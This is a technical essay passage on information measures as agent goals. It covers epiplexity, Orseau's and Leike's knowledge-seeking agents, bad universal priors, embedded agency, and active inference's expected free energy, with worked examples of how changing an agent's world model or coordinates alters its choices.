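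Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define information for an observer with limited computing time. Among all probabilistic models of the data $X$ that run within a time $T$, they choose the model $P$ that minimises

$$|P| + E\big[\log_2 1/P(X)\big].$$

The first term, called *epiplexity*, is the length of the model's program and measures the structure that the observer can extract. The second term, *time-bounded entropy*, measures what still looks random.

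The two parts can differ greatly from the older measures. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. Suppose a 256-bit seed produces a million-bit output. The output's Shannon entropy is 256 bits. Its Kolmogorov complexity is at most 256 bits plus a constant, even with a reasonable time limit, because a program containing the generator and the seed can print it quickly. Finzi and colleagues prove that its time-bounded entropy is nearly a million bits, and its epiplexity almost nothing, for observers limited to polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length). The proof assumes that such generators exist, as cryptographers generally believe.

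Limited time also weakens the protection against relabelling. With unlimited time, any renaming with a short program also has a short program that undoes it by trying every possible input. But a fast renaming may have no fast inverse. Finzi and colleagues show that a renaming adds little to the total if some short, fast program undoes it, but their guarantee doesn't cover other renamings. For example, JAX, a software library for numerical computing, produces random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. This is a one-to-one renaming of a completely predictable record. An agent with the key can undo it quickly, but to an agent without the key the numbers look random.

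The KL divergence also changes when the observer's computing power is limited. *Computational relative entropy* (2025) develops a version of it for quantum states and such observers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some pairs of states have infinite ordinary divergence but zero computational divergence. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026), on machine learning in physics, concludes more generally that the information an observer can use depends on the observer.

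Finzi and colleagues also trained language models on simulated worlds called cellular automata. Each is a row of cells that are on or off, and a fixed rule updates every cell from its own state and those of its two neighbours. Given a random starting row of 64 cells, the models had to predict the row after 48 updates. For an observer with unlimited time, the three rules tested are about equally simple, because a short program can apply any of them.

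| Rule | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Low | Low |
| 30 | High | Low |
| 54 | Medium | High |

An agent that seeks learnable structure would choose rule 54. But the result depends on the kind of observer as well as its computing time. The language models had to discover the calculation by training, and they made no progress on rule 30, although an ordinary computer program can carry out 48 updates of it almost instantly.

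One of Finzi and colleagues' two estimates of epiplexity closely resembles compression progress. They add up the bits needed to encode each piece of data when the network first processes it, then subtract the bits needed to encode the same data with the finished network. An agent rewarded for compression progress would receive the same total if it counted only the bits of encoded data and improved its compressor after every observation. They caution that this estimate is usually several times larger than their stricter one, although the two rank most datasets similarly.

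Their chess experiment tests a relabelling. They wrote each game from a large collection in two formats, one with the moves followed by the final board and the other with the board followed by the moves. A short, fast program can convert one format to the other, so the total for an observer free to rearrange the text should hardly change. But a language model predicts its text in order, and working out the moves from the final board is harder than working out the board from the moves. With a large computing budget, the board-first format had both higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity. With a small budget the gap disappeared, probably because the models learned only surface patterns that both formats share. An agent that seeks epiplexity with a small budget would therefore be indifferent between the formats, but would come to prefer the board-first one if it got more computing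 power.

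## Knowledge-seeking agents that consider every computable world

An agent can use short programs both to record its percepts and to represent hypotheses about the world. Hutter's AIXI does this and acts to collect rewards. Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents have the same beliefs as AIXI but seek information instead of rewards. They are the strongest case for the claim that information goals survive a change of world model, because their hypotheses already include every theory a computer can run.

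### How the agent forms its beliefs

At each step the agent takes an action and receives a percept, both from finite lists. An *environment* $\nu$ is a rule that gives a probability $\nu(e_{1:t}\mid a_{1:t})$ to the first $t$ percepts, given the first $t$ actions. An environment may involve chance, but a computer must be able to calculate its probabilities. The hypothesis class $\mathcal M$ contains every such environment.

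The prior is AIXI's, $w(\nu) = 2^{-K_U(\nu)}$, so each extra bit in an environment's shortest program on the reference computer $U$ halves its weight. To make predictions, the agent averages over all the environments, which gives the *mixture*

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\mid a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu\in\mathcal M} w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{1:t}\mid a_{1:t}).$$

After a history $h$ of actions and percepts, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by how much better that environment predicted the percepts than the mixture did:

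$$w(\nu\mid h) = w(\nu)\,\frac{\nu(e_{1:t}\mid a_{1:t})}{\xi(e_{1:t}\mid a_{1:t})}.$$

AIXI looks for the plan with the highest expected reward under these weights. A knowledge-seeking agent scores a plan by the information it expects to receive up to some later step $m$.

### Entropy or information gain

Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives two such scores. The *entropy-seeking agent*, which goes back to Orseau's 2011 work, maximises the expected surprise of its future percepts $e$:

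$$V_{\text{Ent}} = E_\xi\big[-\log_2 \xi(e\mid h)\big].$$

The *information-seeking agent*, or KL-KSA, comes from Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*. It maximises the expected information gain about which environment it is in:

$$V_{\text{IG}} = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu\mid h)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\nu\,\|\,\xi).$$

Here $\nu$ and $\xi$ stand for the probabilities that each gives to the percepts after history $h$, if the agent follows the plan. To compare the scores, write the surprise of a percept as $-\log_2\xi = \log_2(\nu/\xi) - \log_2\nu$ and average over the environments and the percepts each one predicts:

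$$V_{\text{Ent}} = V_{\text{IG}} + \sum_\nu w(\nu\mid h)\,H(\nu).$$

The extra term measures noise, which is the average entropy the percepts would still have if the agent knew its environment.

Suppose an agent gives equal weight to two worlds, one where a closed box holds a red ball and one where it holds a blue ball. Both worlds also contain a television that shows one of eight patterns at random at each step. Opening the box yields 1 bit of entropy and 1 bit of information about the world. Watching the television yields 3 bits of entropy and no information about the world. An agent that seeks entropy therefore watches the television and never opens the box. An agent that seeks information opens the box, after which neither option has any value to it.

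Orseau acknowledged this defect in a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*. He said that the 2011 agent works only in deterministic worlds and might otherwise stare at a detuned television forever. In a deterministic world the noise term is zero, so the two scores agree.

The two agents can also be described as differing in their hypotheses. Leike and Hutter explain that the predictions of Solomonoff's prior, on which the mixture is modelled, can be obtained by feeding the reference computer an endless string of random bits. For any given string, the computer behaves deterministically. If an agent's hypotheses are these strings, it learns 3 bits about the string from each television pattern, so its information gain equals the entropy-seeker's score. If its hypotheses are chance-based environments, it learns nothing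 from the same pattern.

As with the robot's two models of the heated rock, the predictions are the same and only the ranking of actions differs. The researchers changed the ranking themselves when they moved from the 2011 agent to the 2013 agent.

### An entropy-seeker that learns nothing

Leike and Hutter found another way an entropy-seeker can fail, even when each world gives at most one possible next percept. Some programs in their class print a few percepts and then run forever without printing another. For the agent, such a world has ended, so the mixture's probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1.

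In their example the agent has two actions, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and cares only about the next percept. It gives equal weight to two worlds.

| Action | World 1 | World 2 | Entropy score | Score after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ | shows 0 with probability 0.1, otherwise ends | shows 1 with probability 0.1, otherwise ends | 0.432 | 1 |
| $\beta$ | shows 0 with probability 0.5, otherwise ends | shows 0 with probability 0.5, otherwise ends | 0.5 | 0 |

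Only $\alpha$ can show the agent which world it is in. But the mixture gives each of $\alpha$'s percepts a probability of 0.05, so $\alpha$ has a value of $2 \times 0.05\log_2 20 = 0.432$. This is less than $\beta$'s value of $0.5\log_2 2 = 0.5$, so the agent takes $\beta$ and learns nothing about which world it is in.

Leike and Hutter avoid this by rescaling the mixture so that the probabilities of the next percept add up to 1, which gives the last column. The agent then takes $\alpha$, although $\alpha$ ends the world with probability 0.9 and $\beta$ with probability 0.5. The rescaled formula leaves out the possibility that there will be no next percept, so how the designer treats worlds that end can decide which action the agent prefers.

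### What the agents learn

An agent that uses Bayes' rule with this prior learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, provided that the true environment is in its class, but it may never learn what its other actions would have done. Leike and Hutter report a stronger result for KL-KSA, which also learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take. Orseau and colleagues also prove that KL-KSA does not count noise as information and that it avoids traps it cannot escape. An agent that wanted only correct predictions would be satisfied in a trap where every percept is the same whatever it does, whereas an information-seeker gives such a trap no value.

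The main reason for the stronger result is that the agent has only so much to learn. The expected information gain equals the expected fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs. This entropy starts at the entropy of the prior and cannot fall below zero, so whatever the agent does,

$$\text{expected total gain} \;\le\; H(w) = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\log_2\frac{1}{w(\nu)}.$$

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) use this bound in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* for an agent called Inq, which collects rewards but explores more often when it expects to learn more. If the total is finite, the gain from even the most informative plan of a given length shrinks towards zero. The weight of the true environment $\mu$ stays above some positive number, and the gain from a plan includes this weight times $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu\,\|\,\xi)$. So the predictions of the mixture $\xi$ approach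 those of $\mu$ for every plan of that length, including plans that Inq never carries out.

These results describe long-run behavior. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent can satisfy their criterion by killing itself on the first step, if it then receives no reward whatever it does. Convergence means that the agent does the best it can from the situation it has reached, which may be a poor one.

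### Is there a finite amount to learn?

Whether the bound means anything depends on whether the prior's entropy is finite. For the plain prior $2^{-K_U(\nu)}$ it is infinite. To see why, take a list of very simple worlds, in which a lamp flashes once, at step $n$, and then never again. A program for world $n$ has to specify $n$ and mark where the number ends, which takes at most $\log_2 n + 2\log_2\log_2 n + c$ bits for some constant $c$. World $n$ contributes $K_U 2^{-K_U}$ to the entropy, and this quantity falls as $K_U$ rises beyond 2, so for all but a few worlds

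$$K_U\,2^{-K_U} \;\ge\; \frac{2^{-c}}{n\log_2 n}.$$

The sum of $1/(n\log_2 n)$ over all $n$ diverges, so the lamp worlds alone give the prior infinite entropy. The sum grows so slowly that nearly all of it comes from enormous values of $n$.

Cohen and colleagues instead use weights proportional to $2^{-K(\nu)(1+\varepsilon)}$ for some small positive $\varepsilon$, and explain that this makes the entropy finite. Each world's contribution now includes a factor of $K 2^{-\varepsilon K}$, which has a maximum, and the remaining factors $2^{-K}$ add up to at most 1. But the entropy grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, so how much there is to learn about the world depends partly on the choice of $\varepsilon$.

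Alternatively, the designer can keep the plain prior and limit how far ahead the agent looks. Leike notes that with an infinite horizon, the information-seeking score may not converge unless the agent discounts the future or its prior has finite entropy. A finite horizon avoids this problem, because an agent that receives one of 256 possible percepts at each step can gain at most $8n$ bits in $n$ steps.

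The infinite total is an average over all worlds, and for any single world the agent's task is finite. The mixture assigns every sequence of percepts at least $w(\mu)$ times the probability that the true environment $\mu$ assigns it. An agent that uses the mixture will therefore accumulate, on average, at most $K_U(\mu)$ more bits of surprise than an agent that knew $\mu$ from the start. If the shortest program for the true world is 1,000 bits long, that is an average of at most 1,000 extra bits over the agent's whole life. By the invariance theorem, using a different reference computer changes this bound by at most a constant.

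### Experiments in small worlds

Nobody can run the full agent, because no computer can calculate the mixture exactly. Leike and Hutter prove that an ordinary program can approximate a knowledge-seeker's nearly optimal plans ever more closely, but the program cannot compute how close its approximation is. Experiments therefore use small hypothesis classes.

Orseau and colleagues report that KL-KSA behaved as expected in several toy experiments. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) presents a browser program that compares the agents in a maze on a 10 by 10 grid. The maze has one dispenser, which gives an agent on its square a reward with probability 0.75. In a test with noise, two entropy-seeking agents became "hooked on noise" and did not explore, while the KL agent explored normally. One entropy-seeking agent used the surprise formula above, and the other used a variant that squares probabilities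 instead of taking their logarithms.

Aslanides also varied the hypothesis class. In one version, the agent's hypotheses differed only in the location of the dispenser. In the other, the agent treated each square as a separate unknown, and there the KL agent explored far more effectively than the entropy-seekers. It first reached the dispenser at step 72, and by step 200 it had long since visited every square it could reach and was still looking for more information.

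The hypothesis class had a similar effect on a reward-seeking agent. When its hypotheses treated the squares as separate, the agent kept exploring after finding the only dispenser, because finding one gave it no information about the other squares. In the same kind of maze, an agent whose hypotheses allowed for a single dispenser had no such reason to continue.

### Why a new theory causes no crisis

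De Blanc's agent had a crisis when it gave up classical physics for quantum theory. A universal knowledge-seeker has both theories in its class from the beginning, because a computer can calculate the predictions of either. Suppose that the shortest program for a quantum world is 200 bits longer than the one for a classical world. The quantum world then starts with $2^{-200}$ times the weight of the classical one. If it predicts each percept with 1 bit less surprise on average, the two weights will be about equal after 200 percepts, and after 300 the quantum world will have $2^{100}$ times the weight.

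The goal doesn't have to change while this happens, because the sum in $V_{\text{IG}}$ runs over the same environments before and after, and only their weights change. The universal class already contains the quantum worlds that were missing from the model of LessWrong's diamond-maker.

The goal survives changes in the agent's world model because the class of hypotheses is broad and every hypothesis is a rule about percepts. It matters little that the goal is defined by information. AIXI's goal also stays well defined when the weights shift from classical to quantum worlds, because its reward is part of each percept. The same would be true of a goal to see as much of the colour blue as possible. Goals about atoms or rooms are difficult to state over this class because its environments have only percepts and actions in common.

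In terms of the three changes of model, the agent never undergoes any of them. The class works as an ontology that the designer has made so broad that learning never takes the agent outside it, and whether the goal would survive a relabelling, refinement or replacement doesn't arise. It does arise for the designer, who has to fix several things in advance:

- The list of possible percepts. Every environment in the class assigns probabilities to percepts from this list, so an agent with a new kind of sensor would need a new class.
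- The class itself. Counting random worlds as hypotheses, or leaving them out, determines whether the agent watches the television.
- The prior, including any $\varepsilon$, and the horizon.
- The reference computer, which determines the length of every program and therefore every weight.

Knowledge is objective in the sense that two agents with all of these in common would agree on how much an experiment had taught them, but agents that differ in any of them may disagree.

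### Bad universal priors

Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that the choice of reference computer can greatly affect AIXI's behaviour, even though the invariance theorem limits its effect on description length to a constant. Their *dogmatic prior* makes AIXI follow almost any fixed pattern of behaviour. This prior puts most of its weight on worlds that act normally while the agent keeps to the pattern but give no further reward once it departs from it.

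Suppose a reward-seeking agent is in a library, where it expects a reward of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its prior gives 99.9% of the weight to worlds in which leaving means a reward of 0 forever. The agent stays because it expects a reward of at most 0.001 from leaving. Both kinds of world look the same from inside the library, so the 99.9% never changes and the agent never leaves. This prior is still universal, because it reduces no world's weight by more than a factor of 1,000, which is equivalent to adding about 10 bits to that world's shortest program.

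Leike concludes from such cases that AIXI's optimality is subjective, because the choice of prior can make a Bayesian agent behave arbitrarily badly. He states the theorems for reward-seeking agents, and they apply only partly to knowledge-seeking agents.

Put an information-seeker in the same library, and suppose that it cannot come back if it leaves. With probability 99.9% it will find a screen that stays blank forever, and with probability 0.1% one of 1,024 equally likely rooms. Leaving is worth

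$$0.0114 + 0.001 \times 10 = 0.0214 \text{ bits},$$

where the first term is the value of finding out whether the warning was true. The agent stays as long as it expects to learn more than this from the books. But the books contain a limited amount of information, and once the agent has nearly exhausted them it will leave to see what is outside. The reward-seeker has no such reason to go, because its 0.1 never runs out.

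The dogmatic prior can therefore delay an information-seeker but not hold it forever. This agrees with the results of Orseau and colleagues, whose agent works for any prior over a countable class and learns the results of actions it has not taken. But the designer can make the delay arbitrarily long by giving the interesting rooms smaller probabilities, which makes leaving worth less. If the agent's lifetime is finite and the library keeps offering it something to learn, it may never leave. An entropy-seeker has even less protection, because a detuned television in the library would supply entropy forever and keep the agent there.

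Another of Leike's constructions, the *indifference prior*, carries over in full to knowledge-seeking agents for a limited number of steps. It describes a world in which, at each step, a hidden random bit determines whether the agent's two buttons keep their usual effects or swap them. Each button is equally likely to have either effect, and because every step has its own bit, working out the earlier bits doesn't help with the next. All plans have the same expected reward, entropy and information gain, because averaging over all possible sequences of bits gives every plan the same score. The agent's behaviour then depends only on how it breaks ties. The swapping covers a fixed number of steps, so an agent with a longer horizon can have a preference again.

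Leike's third example, the Gödel prior, concerns AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI that follows only policies whose value it can prove. Under this prior, AIXItl cannot prove anything about any policy. A knowledge-seeker would face this problem only if it also chose its actions by searching for proofs.

For reward-seekers, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions extra exploration as a remedy, such as *Thompson sampling*, in which the agent draws one environment at random according to its current weights, acts for a while as if that environment were real, and then draws again. Such exploration can free an agent from a bad prior in the long run, but the prior still influences what the agent does first.

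### Agents that are part of the world they model

All of this assumes that the true environment is in the class, which is doubtful if the agent is part of the world. In the framework above, the agent's reasoning happens outside the environment, and only its actions and percepts cross the boundary. Orseau called this framework dualist in his interview with MIRI, because a real program runs on a computer that is part of the world and obeys its laws.

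AIXI is not computable, so no computable world can contain an exact copy of it. The same is true of any agent whose decisions require the exact mixture. An agent that considers "every computable world" therefore gives no weight to a world in which it meets another agent of its own kind. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* discusses why a world with a second AIXI falls outside AIXI's class, and proposes a framework for several learning agents.

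Leike's thesis offers a way to close the gap for a group of agents by constructing a larger class of worlds, which contains the policies of Bayesian agents that reason over that same class. An ordinary program can still approximate everything in it. Agents that use Thompson sampling over this class learn to play against each other so that none could gain much by changing its strategy. The larger class matters for the question of ontology because it shows that the class of computable worlds is not the broadest one available. An agent limited to computable worlds cannot move to the larger class by Bayes' rule, because no amount of evidence can raise a weight of zero.

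Orseau and Ring dropped the boundary between agent and environment. They consider a block of memory on a computer in a realistic world, and ask which initial contents of that memory would lead to the best future according to some measure of utility. Orseau argues that this is more accurate, since an artificial agent could copy itself or spread its parts over many machines. But an information goal is defined in terms of percepts, and a block of memory has no predefined percepts. Someone has to make a claim about the world by deciding which events in it count as the agent's observations.

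*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines a simpler change, called *joint AIXI*. The agent uses one universal distribution to predict both its percepts and its own actions, as if the same laws produced both. Researchers had usually assumed without proof that this would fail, but the paper reports some positive results as well as negative ones.

Orseau defended the security of information goals by telling MIRI that "knowledge cannot be faked by manipulating the environment", since the agent already knows whatever it would put there. That holds for an agent that knows its own actions in advance, but an agent with a joint model has to predict them, so it can learn something from its own behaviour. An entropy-seeker with a joint model could raise its score by acting erratically if the score counted actions as well as percepts. An information-seeker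 could raise its score by finding out which program it is. Whether that is a distraction or a legitimate part of learning about the world depends on what its designer wanted it to learn.

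## Free-energy minimisation: which of its terms depend on the model

Leike and Orseau's knowledge-seekers want only information. *Active inference*, a theory of perception and action that grew out of the neuroscientist Karl Friston's work on the brain, starts from a different quantity, *free energy*. Its proponents use free energy to explain both agents' curiosity and their pursuit of ordinary goals such as staying warm. Free energy is a sum of terms, and a change in how the agent describes the world affects only some of them.

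### Surprise plus a divergence

Suppose an agent makes an observation $o$ and wants to infer the hidden state $s$ that caused it. It has a *generative model*, which gives a joint probability $p(s,o)$ to every combination of state and observation. Bayes' rule gives the exact answer, $p(s\mid o) = p(s,o)/p(o)$, but computing $p(o)$ means adding up the joint probabilities of all the hidden states, and there may be far too many of them. The agent can instead keep an approximate belief $q(s)$ and compute the *variational free energy*,

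$$F = \sum_s q(s)\log_2\frac{q(s)}{p(s,o)}.$$

Substituting $p(s,o) = p(s\mid o)\,p(o)$ splits this into two parts:

$$F = \log_2\frac{1}{p(o)} + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(s)\,\|\,p(s\mid o)\big).$$

The first part is the surprise of the observation, and the second is a KL divergence that measures how far the agent's belief is from the exact posterior. Since a KL divergence cannot be negative, $F$ is an upper bound on surprise. The agent can lower $F$ without knowing $p(o)$, and minimising $F$ brings its belief as close to the exact posterior as its approximation allows.

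Suppose the robot with the rock runs its scratch test, which is right 90% of the time, and the result indicates the first mineral. That result had a probability of 1/2, so the surprise is 1 bit. If the robot ignores the result and keeps assigning 50% to each mineral, the KL term is 0.74 bits and the free energy is 1.74 bits. If it raises the first mineral to 90%, the KL term is zero and the free energy is 1 bit.

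Variational free energy takes its name from thermodynamics, where free energy is the energy available to do physical work. An agent that minimises variational free energy doesn't necessarily use less fuel. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) criticises Friston's early writings for often conflating the two quantities.

Relabelling the hidden states changes neither part, because $p(o)$ doesn't depend on them and the KL divergence is invariant. Relabelling a continuous observation changes only the surprise. If the agent describes a square by its area instead of its side, the probability density for a square with side 1.5 falls by a factor of 3, and its surprise rises by 1.58 bits. This increase is the same for every belief the agent might hold about the square, so an agent that is only interpreting what it has already seen settles on the same belief in either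 coordinate.

Refining the hidden states can raise the KL term even if the model's predictions stay the same. Suppose the robot has heated the rock and seen it glow red, one of four equally likely colours, but has not updated its beliefs. If its model has two minerals and random colours, its free energy is 2 bits, all of it surprise, because the colour gives no evidence about the mineral. If the model includes the four varieties that determine the colour, the robot's unchanged belief still gives some probability to varieties that the colour has ruled out, so the KL term is infinite. Once the robot updates correctly, its free energy is 2 bits in both models.

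### From observations to plans

Actions change what the agent will observe, so the agent also has to score observations it hasn't made yet. Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues (2021), in *Active inference, Bayesian optimal design, and expected utility*, do this with the *expected free energy* of a plan $\pi$:

$$G(\pi) = E\big[\log_2 Q(s\mid\pi) - \log_2 P(s,o)\big].$$

Here $Q(s\mid\pi)$ is the probability the agent gives to state $s$ if it follows the plan, and the average runs over the states and observations it then predicts. The joint distribution $P$ now does a second job, because it also expresses what the agent wants. Write it as $P(s\mid o)\,C(o)$, where $C(o)$ is high for observations the agent prefers. If $P(s\mid o)$ equals the belief $Q(s\mid o,\pi)$ that the agent would reach after seeing $o$, then

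$$G(\pi) = -\,E\left[\log_2\frac{Q(s\mid o,\pi)}{Q(s\mid\pi)}\right] - E\big[\log_2 C(o)\big].$$

The first expectation is the information gain about the hidden state. The second is the expected log probability, under the agent's preferences, of what it will see. If the two beliefs differ, $G$ exceeds the right-hand side by a KL divergence.

An agent that minimises $G$ therefore trades information against preferred outcomes at a fixed rate. One bit of expected information makes up for an outcome with half the preferred probability. Sajid and colleagues show that the agent maximises information gain if the preference term is removed, and expected utility, with $\log C(o)$ as the utility, if the information term is removed. In their simulations of a T-shaped maze, the agent that maximised expected utility exploited what it knew and ignored informative cues, whereas the agent that minimised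 expected free energy sought information in pursuit of its goal.

*A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) also gives an equivalent form, *ambiguity* plus *risk*:

$$G(\pi) = E\big[H(o\mid s)\big] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(o\mid\pi)\,\|\,C(o)\big).$$

Ambiguity is the uncertainty about the observation that would remain if the agent knew the state. Risk is the KL divergence of the agent's predicted observations from its preferred ones. The two forms are equal because the information gain is the entropy of the predicted observations minus the ambiguity, and that entropy combines with the preference term to make the risk.

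### The two machines again

When the agent relabels a continuous observation, information gain and risk stay the same, because both are averages of the log of a ratio of probabilities. Ambiguity is a differential entropy and the preference term is the expected log of a single density, so both shift by the average log of the stretching factor. $G$ therefore shifts by that amount whichever form the agent uses.

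This shift can reverse a choice between the machines that cut squares, A with sides from 1 to 2 and B with sides from 3 to 3.9. Suppose the agent's preferred density for the side is 1/5 from 0 to 3 and 2/5 from 3 to 4. The agent learns nothing about a hidden state from either machine's output, so the information gain is zero and the expected free energy equals the expected surprise relative to the preferences. This is $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits for A and $\log_2 2.5 = 1.32$ bits for B.

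If the agent describes the squares by area, the stretching factor adds 1.56 bits to A and 2.78 to B.

| | A, by side | B, by side | A, by area | B, by area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | 0 | −0.15 | 1.56 | 2.63 |
| Risk | 2.32 | 1.47 | 2.32 | 1.47 |
| Expected free energy | 2.32 | 1.32 | 3.88 | 4.10 |

The agent chooses B when it records sides and A when it records areas. Translating its preferences exactly from sides to areas preserves the probability of every range of squares but changes the density. The preferred density per unit of side is 0.2 around a side of 1.5 and 0.4 around a side of 3.5. Per unit of area, these become 0.067 and 0.057, so the smaller squares now have the higher preferred density.

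An agent with no preferences can acquire some by switching from sides to areas. If it prefers all sides from 0 to 4 equally, its expected surprise is 2 bits for both machines. When it describes the squares by area, the figures are 3.56 bits for A and 4.78 for B, so it now prefers A. The switch makes this agent favour small squares, whereas it made the entropy-seeker favour large ones.

### Two ways to fix the preference term

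One remedy is to treat the logarithm of the preferred density as an ordinary utility function. The agent assigns each square a value while it is measuring sides, then keeps that value when it switches to areas, leaving out the stretching factor. Its expected utility for each machine stays the same, and so does its choice. However, the values no longer define a probability density over areas, so they aren't a prior in the agent's model.

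The other remedy is to minimise the risk alone. This ranks B first in both descriptions and keeps the preferences as a probability distribution, but it is a different goal. *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) compares two objectives for an agent with a desired distribution over observations. An *evidence objective* maximises the expected log probability of the observations under the desired distribution. A *divergence objective* minimises the KL divergence from the predicted distribution to the desired one. They differ by the entropy of the predicted observations, so an agent with a divergence objective favours varied observations as well as desirable ones.

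Suppose the desired distribution gives red 0.9 and green 0.1, and the agent has one button for each colour. With an evidence objective, it always presses red, because red has a surprisal of 0.15 bits under the desired distribution and green has 3.32. With a divergence objective, it presses green one time in ten, because that brings the divergence to zero. Millidge and colleagues point out that people often behave like this in choice experiments, where it is called probability matching and usually counts as irrational. An agent that switches to the divergence objective to protect itself from relabelling may therefore also start to randomise.

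An agent can't use both remedies at once. If it fixes a utility for each outcome and builds a new distribution from those utilities in each description, its expected utilities keep their ranking but its KL divergences change. If it carries one distribution over to every description, the KL divergences stay fixed but the expected log densities change. The agent has to decide whether its preferences are basically utilities or probabilities to know which score should stay the same.

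Sajid and colleagues assume a finite list of observations. Relabelling these is harmless, but splitting one into several can change the agent's choice. Suppose an agent minimises expected surprisal under its preferences, and gives being indoors a preferred probability of 0.6 and being outdoors 0.4. The surprisal is then 0.74 bits indoors and 1.32 bits outdoors. The agent learns to tell the kitchen from the hall, and divides the 0.6 equally between them. If the door leads to either room with equal probability, the expected surprisal of going indoors rises to 1.74 bits, so the agent goes outdoors.

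The information-gain term may cancel this. If the agent's model includes the room as a hidden state, the agent gains 1 bit of information by seeing which room it is in, and the expected free energy of going indoors returns to 0.74 bits. If the model treats the difference between the rooms as noise, there is no information gain to cancel it. The risk is 0.74 bits in either case, but only because the door leads to the two rooms in the proportions the agent prefers. If it always led to the kitchen, the risk would also be 1.74 bits.

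### Preferences written as beliefs

Active inference expresses a goal as a prior probability. An agent that wants to be warm has a model in which it expects to be warm, and it acts to make this expectation come true. The goal is still separate from inference, although the theory appears to contain only beliefs and surprise. Millidge and colleagues observe that Bayesian inference by itself contains no notion of reward, and they describe the desired distribution as "separate and exogenous", so somebody, or evolution, has to supply it.

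Free-energy minimisation therefore contains an object-level goal whenever the agent's preferences are about things in its world model. Sajid and colleagues define one such version of expected free energy, with a risk term that compares the hidden states the agent predicts with those it prefers, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q(s\mid\pi)\,\|\,P(s))$. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024), which tries to unify four formulations of expected free energy, also uses this form.

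Suppose de Blanc's agent has preferences of this kind, and its prior $P(s)$ gives high probability to motions of atoms that correspond to the set temperature. When the agent adopts a quantum model, it can still seek information, since computing how much each plan will bring needs only the new model's probabilities. But it can't compute the risk term, because a KL divergence cannot compare a prediction about quantum states with a preference about atoms. The agent therefore cannot pursue the set temperature unless it translates its preferences into the new model.

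Preferences about observations avoid this crisis, as AIXI's rewards do. An agent can keep preferring a thermometer reading of 20 degrees even if its theory of heat changes, but it then wants the reading rather than the warm room.

In *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*, Hafner, Ortega and colleagues (2020) use a single *target distribution* as both the agent's model of the world and its preferences. Perception moves the agent's beliefs towards the target, and action moves the world towards it. Hafner and colleagues expect such an agent to settle in a niche where it meets each kind of input in proportion to how well its model predicts that input. They recommend flexible world models, which predict many kinds of input well and so lead to large niches, and think this could make task rewards optional.

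For an agent of this kind, each new model includes its own preferences, so there are no old ones to translate and the goal always stays defined. But the ranking of the agent's actions changes whenever the model does. If its first model gives little probability to thunder, the agent avoids storms, and if it later learns to predict storms well, it may go and watch them. This may be what a designer wants from a curious machine, but it is no use for a machine meant to look after a greenhouse.

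Hafner and colleagues also say that minimising surprise amounts to minimising the divergence when the entropy of the inputs is the same whatever the agent does, for example because every input has the same amount of noise. Whether this holds depends on how the agent describes its inputs. If a machine cuts squares with sides accurate to within a tenth of a unit, the noise is the same for squares of every size when the agent records side lengths, but increases with size when it records areas.

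Some work on active inference presents expected free energy as following from variational free energy, but the 2018 framework of Biehl and colleagues allows other motivations to replace expected free energy. Including the preference term, and with it the dependence on the model, is therefore a design choice.

### Does everything that persists minimise surprise?

Friston's *free energy principle* makes a much stronger claim. An organism stays within a narrow range of states, such as a certain body temperature, and would die if it strayed far outside it. *The free energy principle for action and perception* (2017) reports the argument that organisms must therefore limit the dispersion of their states "by the very fact of their existence". States an organism seldom occupies are surprising by definition, so staying alive looks like keeping surprise low. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues extend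 this to all things that persist in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), asking "if things exist, what must they do?"

If they are right, an agent wouldn't need to adopt surprise minimisation as a goal, because any agent that lasted would already follow it, whatever world model it had. The mathematics starts with a system whose state $x$ changes according to

$$\dot x = f(x) + \omega,$$

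where $f$ is the average direction of change, or *flow*, and $\omega$ is random noise. If the system persists, the probability of finding it in each state settles into a stable density $p(x)$. The flow then splits into three parts:

$$f(x) = -\,\Gamma\,\nabla\Im(x) + Q\,\nabla\Im(x) - \Lambda(x), \qquad \Im(x) = -\ln p(x).$$

The first part moves the system towards less surprising states, at a rate set by the noise strength, $\Gamma$. The second circulates it among states of equal surprise, and $\Lambda$ is a correction that keeps the density constant. *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2024) states the strong form of the conclusion, that if a system has a suitable boundary, its dynamics "can always be written as a gradient flow on surprisal".

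The surprise in this equation is the logarithm of a density over states, so it has the same weakness as the surprise of a square. Suppose a biologist records the natural logarithm of a bacterial colony's fluctuating size and finds a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred on the logarithm of 1,000. The least surprising colony then has 1,000 cells. A colleague who records the number of cells finds a skewed distribution that peaks at about 368. Both can describe the colony as drawn towards its least surprising state, but they disagree about which state that is.

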